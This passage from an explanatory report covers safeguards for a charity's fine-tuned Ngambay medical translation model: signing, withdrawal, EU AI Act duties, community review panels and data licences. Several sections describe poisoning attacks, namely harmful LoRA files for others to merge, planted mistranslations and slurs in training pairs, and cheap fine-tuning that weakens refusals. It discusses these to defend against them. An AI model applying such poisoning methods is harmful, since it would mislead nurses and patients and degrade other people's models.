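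A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the model may still be faulty. A charity that unknowingly trained on corrupted data, for example, would sign the corrupted model. Signing also fails if someone steals the private key or if users don't check the signature, and many will not unless their software does it for them.

Each smaller format needs its own signature because converting a model changes the file and therefore its hash. The charity should make the common formats itself. Otherwise, users will get them from strangers and have no simple way to tell whether anything was added during conversion.

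Many developers publish only the small LoRA file, which users combine with the original model. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can release a harmful LoRA file and wait for others to merge it. The finished weights are W + BA, where W is the original model's weights and BA is the change computed from the LoRA file, so a signature on BA does not verify W. The charity should therefore also sign a note containing the hash of the original model it used in its tests.

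### Withdrawing a bad version

Suppose a nurse reports, six months after release, that the model gives the wrong name for a malaria medicine. The charity traces the error to a group of bad sentence pairs in the training data, retrains the model and publishes a corrected version.

The charity can replace the model on its own server, as Meta could with Instagram's, but not the copies that people have downloaded. It can also remove the file from public repositories, notify the users it knows about and publish the hash of the withdrawn version. The clinics' application can check for withdrawn hashes whenever it goes online, but a phone in a rural clinic may stay offline for weeks. Other developers may also have built new models on the bad one, and the check would miss these because their hashes are different.

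Withdrawing a model can also be dangerous. A clinic with no other translator might be better off with a prominent warning about one medicine than with no software until the new version arrives. The charity should keep the last good version ready as a replacement, and record the data used for each release so that it can tell which versions share the fault.

A community that relies on a company's server can also lose a good model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may act faster for safety or compliance reasons. It scheduled the shutdown of customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for 23 October 2026. A charity with a downloaded model can keep its good copies, although it cannot recall every bad copy.

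### European Union rules for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository where people in the EU can download it counts as putting it on the market, even if the developer is in Chad. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the model's "provider" is the developer who uploads it, not the company that runs the repository.

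The guidelines treat someone who modifies such a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. It estimates the number of arithmetic operations as

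C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. One of its examples is a model with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens. Suppose that the charity started from that model:

original training: 6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²³

threshold: 1.8 × 10²³ / 3 = 6 × 10²²

At 200 tokens a pair, ten passes over 11,000 pairs in both directions come to 44 million tokens. The charity's run would therefore use about

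6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (44 × 10⁶) = 6.6 × 10¹⁷

That is about 90,000 times below the threshold, and LoRA needs somewhat less computing than this formula assumes. To reach a third of the original training, the charity would need 4 trillion tokens, or 20 billion sentence pairs. If it could neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original had taken, it would use a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²², and its run would still be 50,000 times too small. (A higher fixed threshold applies to models with systemic risk.)

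A small LoRA run will therefore not make the charity a provider under the Commission's usual test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit, and according to the guidelines, few current modifications reach it. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the charity did cross the limit, it would have to document only its own changes and data.

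This spares small developers duties that many could not meet, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. A hundred harmful examples were enough to weaken refusals across nine languages, and training on them takes far less computing than the charity's legitimate project. Lowering the threshold might not help much, because most of the duties concern paperwork and a saboteur is unlikely to describe the training data accurately to the Commission.

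The company that made the original model must still document it for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives both kinds of documentation if the model has a genuinely free and open licence and the company doesn't charge for it. The charity may then receive only the summary, which does not have to list individual sentences.

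Providers of models with systemic risk do not get this waiver. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. When someone else makes a large change to a model, the Commission moves responsibility to them, partly because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects. By that reasoning, the original provider should probably consider the risks of smaller changes, including cheap fine-tuning.

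These rules may not apply to a model that can only translate. The guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computing its training took, because its range of tasks is too narrow. They do not list translation as an example, but the same reasoning would probably apply to NLLB-200. A translation model adapted from a general one can often still answer questions, so it is harder to exclude.

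Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

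Businesses that build on a model can now complain to the Commission if they think its provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or security, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Separate rules cover finished products. Someone who built the charity's model into an application for European hospitals could have duties as the application's provider, even though the charity had none as the model's provider. If the application counted as a stand-alone high-risk system, the rules for it would apply from 2 December 2027.

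## Safeguards run by language communities

The EU's rules require almost nothing of a charity that fine-tunes a small translation model, and the company that hosts the training may employ nobody who reads Ngambay. Most of the checking therefore falls to people who speak the language. They can test a model before its release, report faults afterwards and decide who may use their text. This takes time and money, and a data licence gives little protection against someone determined to do harm.

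### Why the same fault does more damage

A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Javanese has 83 million speakers, and Arabic has 335 million but makes up less than 0.5% of web content, according to Lucas and colleagues. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) classes Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua and the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb as low-resource because training data is scarce. Estonian has only about a million speakers, but EU institutions have translated a great deal of official text into it. Translation software works less well when a language has little text, and its mistakes are noticed by fewer people when the language has few speakers. Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of southern Brazil with about 8,000 speakers, is short of both text and speakers.

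More than half of the world's people lack strong digital support for their first language, and unreliable machine translation is one result, according to the *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's book on digital multilingualism. A nurse who speaks one of those languages may have no second translation to compare with a doubtful one.

Companies also employ few people to read smaller languages. Moderator numbers give a rough idea of how few, although moderators check users' posts rather than translations. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the EU in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. YouTube had 4,187 moderators for English and ten for Estonian, according to figures collected by INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate.

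Some smaller languages have more moderators per post than larger ones. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts, according to The Media Leader. But other languages have no moderators at all. Outsiders can make these comparisons only because EU law requires platforms to publish the figures. Platforms don't have to publish them for Ngambay, and compliance is patchy even for the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram reported the accuracy of their automated moderation for all 24, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

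Translations are also hard to check when most of the available text comes from a few sources. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, built a Guarani Mbya–English translation model from the New Testament and the publications of one linguist, Robert Dooley. If Dooley had misunderstood a word, the error could appear in both the training and the test sentences, and the model would score well for repeating it.

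Speakers who find an error may struggle to get it fixed. Google Translate's Contribute tool once let volunteers write better translations. Google (2024) switched it off, saying its systems had improved, and left users with a general feedback option. On Google's public help forum, a complaint about offensive translations of Italian web pages drew five replies but no recommended answer. Italian has tens of millions of speakers who might support such a complaint.

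### Bible text in a Guarani Mbya translation model

The Bible is often the largest source of translated text in an Indigenous language. Missionaries produced many of its translations to convert people, and many Indigenous communities in the Americas associate the book with violence and colonial rule. Domingues and colleagues therefore call it "culturally toxic" training data in this setting, while acknowledging that it is sacred to some Indigenous people. They wanted to know what a translation model would gain from training on it.

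The team, from IBM Research and a university in Rio de Janeiro, fine-tuned a German–English model with 315 million weights. One dataset contained 3,155 pairs of everyday sentences from stories, teaching texts and a dictionary, and another contained 6,340 pairs of New Testament verses. The team also tried Bible translations in 39 Indigenous languages together, a total of 162,225 pairs. The scores below are in chrF, which works like ChrF++ but compares only characters.

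| Fine-tuning data | Score on 300 everyday sentences | Score on 970 Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 |
| Guarani Mbya Bible | 20 | 46 |
| Bible in 39 languages | 19 | 39 |
| Everyday sentences | 25 | 21 |
| Guarani Mbya Bible, then everyday sentences | 32 | 35 |
| Guarani Mbya Bible and everyday sentences together | 32 | 50 |

A model trained only on the Bible translated everyday speech poorly. It translated a sentence meaning "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you". A nurse who didn't know Guarani Mbya could easily take that for the patient's real question. Training on everyday sentences worked better, even with half as many of them, and adding the Guarani Mbya Bible to them raised the score from 25 to 32. Adding texts in the other 38 languages brought no further gain, so there was no technical reason to use those communities' texts.

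The team then read all 300 everyday translations from the model trained on both datasets together. They found possible traces of the Bible in 14 (4.7%), though only two were clear. In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". Some of the other 12 are doubtful, such as one containing the word "dove". A classifier trained to find abuse would probably pass all 14, because the offence lies in the history behind the words.

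Training on the Bible first and the everyday sentences second might leave fewer biblical traces. The model's score on Bible verses fell from 46 to 35 after the second round, which suggests that this round partly undid the first. Domingues and colleagues don't report a count of traces for that version.

The case for using the Bible is weaker than the rise from 25 to 32 suggests. Even the best model often mistranslated simple sentences, so the model wasn't fit for use in a clinic, whether or not it was trained on the Bible. More everyday text might also have raised the score as much. With 500, 1,000 and 1,500 everyday pairs the model scored 16, 18 and 20, and with the full set it scored 25. If the score kept rising at that rate, about 2,000 more pairs would bring it to 32, though that is a guess beyond the measured range. A paid translator could probably write 2,000 short sentences in a few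 weeks, and the community could choose the subjects.

Domingues and colleagues leave the decision to the language's speakers, but advise against general release because the model could misrepresent Guarani culture to outsiders. They suggest that if people urgently need a translator, the better model should be limited to users who understand the risk, and its output should be monitored. The charity in Chad faces a similar choice, since much of the text that Alastruey and colleagues gathered for small languages came from the Bible. Ngambay speakers may not object to training on Bible text, but the charity should ask them first.

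### What a data licence can prevent

A community that collects its own text or recordings can set conditions on their use. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, does this through Kaitiakitanga licences, named after a Māori word for guardianship. One of them, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the API that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's speech tools. Users may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori language data, or to mine Māori data. People who submit data to the tools remain the guardians of that data. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

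Te Hiku could sue someone who broke the agreement, or cut off their access. Cutting off access is probably the better protection against a hostile user, because people who only send requests to a server never receive the model's weights and can't fine-tune them. To sue, Te Hiku would have to know who the person is, and a court would need jurisdiction over them. Kukutai adds that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognize collective privacy, so Te Hiku has little legal protection beyond the contract.

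The licence also does not cover recordings that companies find elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper on web audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. ChatGPT already writes fluent standard Māori, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig was still urging people to keep their data under Māori control, as Hill (2026) reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*.

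The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), written for African language data, sets different terms for users in rich and poor countries. People in developing countries may use and adapt a dataset if they credit its makers and share their own versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's owner, such as money, computing power or training. Okorie and Omino (2025), who drafted the licence, argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that standard open licences overlook inequality between users.

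The first dataset released under the NOODL licence was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers. Contributors chose the licence in workshops. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026), a set of recordings in a Cameroonian language, also uses NOODL, although *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes the Dholuo dataset as the licence's only use so far. The institute added conditions that limit the recordings to research and forbid redistribution.

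Tarkowski wrote for the Mozilla Foundation, which supported NOODL's development, but points out serious gaps in the licence. It is unclear what a community could do if a company ignored the terms. The duty to provide a benefit also doesn't apply to users in China, where some of the largest AI companies are based. The research lab Lelapa AI has since written a variant, the Esethu licence, which distinguishes between Africa and the rest of the world.

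NOODL mainly concerns who profits from the data. Someone in a developing country who used the data to train a model to insult a rival group would owe the community no benefit, and could ignore the licence anyway.

Neither licence is much use against planted mistranslations, because the person who plants one adds data instead of taking it. NOODL's drafters do promote a "split sheet", which lists each contributor's role and share of the work so that they get credit and payment. A charity that also recorded which sentences each person supplied could use the list to trace altered sentence pairs.

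### Reviewers who can delay a release

Te Hiku doesn't release a model until its language specialists are satisfied. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe how this worked in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. Their speech-recognition model tended to lose text when a second person began to speak. The specialists prepared an hour of radio news to test this, and the next version handled changes of speaker better and made fewer errors overall.

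But the two or three specialists who read its transcripts found a new fault. People in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h". Earlier versions had still spelled these words correctly, but the new one sometimes split *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The specialists held the model back, even though its average error rate had fallen. They were willing to tolerate another new error, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences remained grammatical.

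The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had caused the spelling fault. They added about 90 hours of Māori recordings, many with regional speech, and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language audio. The next version passed review and had a lower error rate.

The charity in Chad could adapt this arrangement by paying six Ngambay speakers from different dialect areas and social groups, at least one of them a nurse. Each group would contribute names and insults to a private test set, since outsiders may not recognize a slur. No reviewer should see the whole list, because in a small community a person who altered the training data might know a reviewer or be one.

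The charity should also agree in advance which errors will stop a release, such as a wrong medicine, a missing "not" or an added slur. Clumsy grammar can be fixed later. A delay does little harm if clinics can keep using the previous version. Before a first release, the charity could let clinics use the model for appointment letters while the panel finishes checking medical terms.

Leoni and colleagues give staff numbers but no costs. For a rough estimate, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour and that three people read each one. If the charity tests 100 terms in 14 sentences each, it has 1,400 translations to check:

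1,400 × 3 / 100 = 42 hours

Reviewers have to read the source as well as the translation, so 84 hours is more realistic. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, each release would cost $1,260 to review. Ten training passes over the charity's 11,000 pairs in both directions would cost about $19 at Thinking Machines' price for an eight-billion-parameter model. A grant that pays only for computing would therefore leave most of the cost uncovered.

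Reading everything that users write would cost far more. The same study estimates that human review of 80% of hateful tweets in eight languages would take about 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue. A test before release costs the same however many people use the model. The cost is about 16 cents per speaker of Guarani Mbya and almost nothing per speaker of Javanese, so a panel would be far easier to fund for a low-resource language with many speakers.

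An agreement to share data can also require a review of the tools built with it. In 2024 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gave Te Hiku access to archive recordings for developing its tools. The conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) forbid profit from the access and any reuse beyond the agreed purpose. They also require a check of how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

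### Reporting errors after release

A panel will miss errors in words it didn't test, so users need a public way to report them. The charity should accept reports in Ngambay, including voice messages from people who don't write it. A second speaker should confirm each report before anyone changes the model, because a saboteur could report a correct name as an error. The charity can publish confirmed errors and the model versions they affect, leaving out anything that identifies a patient.

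The form should record the model version automatically, because the person reporting a problem may not know it. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell's post *Māori language governance & removal* proposed that Whisper's developers work with Māori and retrain the model without their language. The first reply pointed out that the request was attached to an English-only version. A nurse who gets a wrong translation on her phone is even less likely to know which version produced it.

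People also need a way to appeal if the developer ignores them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take platforms' moderation decisions to independent dispute bodies. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so this doesn't mean platforms are wrong half the time. The procedure would have been little help to the Palestinians whose Instagram profiles gained the word "terrorists", because they had no moderation decision to appeal. A charity could set up a similar process by asking a respected outsider, such as a retired interpreter, to hear disputes.

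### The case for social and technical safeguards

Lucas and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that developers can't make safety equal across languages by adding more training at the end. Safety training often uses a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model learns to prefer the better ones. In the research they review, reward models were right 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% to 50% in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

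The paper's technical proposal is to teach a model about safety during its first training, before it learns to follow instructions. Only the original developer can do that, but a community that fine-tunes a finished model can still use the paper's social proposals. The community's speakers would define local harms, such as slurs against a caste or ethnic group, while rules against the gravest harms, such as help with weapons, would apply everywhere. Speakers could allow research on their data but forbid commercial use, or refuse to share it at all. Developers would report successful attacks and wrongful refusals side by side for each language, after fluent speakers had checked the results.

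The paper's experiment supports only part of its argument. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. Accuracy was 82.8% for standard American English and averaged 67.1% for the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost closed the gap, although the models still missed more harmful text in six dialects. Lucas and colleagues stress the remaining gap, but their experiment shows that later training can fix most of the problem when somebody supplies the right examples, which is a good reason to involve speakers.

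The paper's main figures for harmful answers come from Shen and colleagues' GPT-4 tests, which Lucas and colleagues say need replication. The newer commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not always do worse in low-resource languages. The argument for social safeguards would hold even if the gap disappeared, because a model that refused every harmful request could still call a people by a name they consider an insult.

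### Delay, representation and unpaid work

Community control can slow down useful tools. RNZ and Te Hiku signed a first agreement in December 2023, and consultation with Māori followed. They announced the collaboration nine months later, although it covered only recordings that RNZ had already broadcast. Te Hiku's guidance in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters, so other developers may wait longer. During these delays, companies that collect text from the web without asking can continue to do so.

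Some supporters of open data feared that NOODL would close off a shared resource. Tarkowski disagrees because anyone can still get the data, and many users need no permission. His answer is less convincing for a small clinic in a rich country that serves Dholuo-speaking migrants, because the clinic would have to negotiate a benefit first. A community could avoid such delays by approving health projects in advance and requiring individual permission only for other uses.

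Reviewers may also fail to represent everyone. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, and its specialists caught a fault that affected their region's speech. They might miss a fault in another dialect, and a panel from elsewhere might have missed this one. Keegan, who works on Māori voice software at the University of Waikato, argues for tools that speak different dialects instead of a single standard form, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). Licences are also disputed. Taiuru, a Māori scholar, has proposed five alternatives to Te Hiku's licence, arguing that debates about data have usually ignored traditional Māori ideas of property.

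Censors can also use the power to define harm. Lucas and colleagues cite a count of at least 22 countries that require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. Reviewers chosen by a government could list the usual name for a massacre as offensive and stop a model from translating it. Speakers could spot this more easily if the charity published how it chooses its reviewers, each word the panel blocks, and any member's dissent.

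The objection about unpaid work is the hardest to answer. Google credited the volunteers who used Contribute with helping it add languages and improve translations, then closed the tool, as Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* reports. On the Greenlandic Wikipedia, one administrator was left to remove other people's machine-made text. When speakers check models without pay, the people most exposed to the errors also have to find them, and reading slurs against their own group is unpleasant. NOODL could be one source of wages, since it lets a dataset's owner choose the benefit that users in rich countries must provide. The charity could ask a company that wants its Ngambay sentences to pay for a year of reviewing before downloading them.
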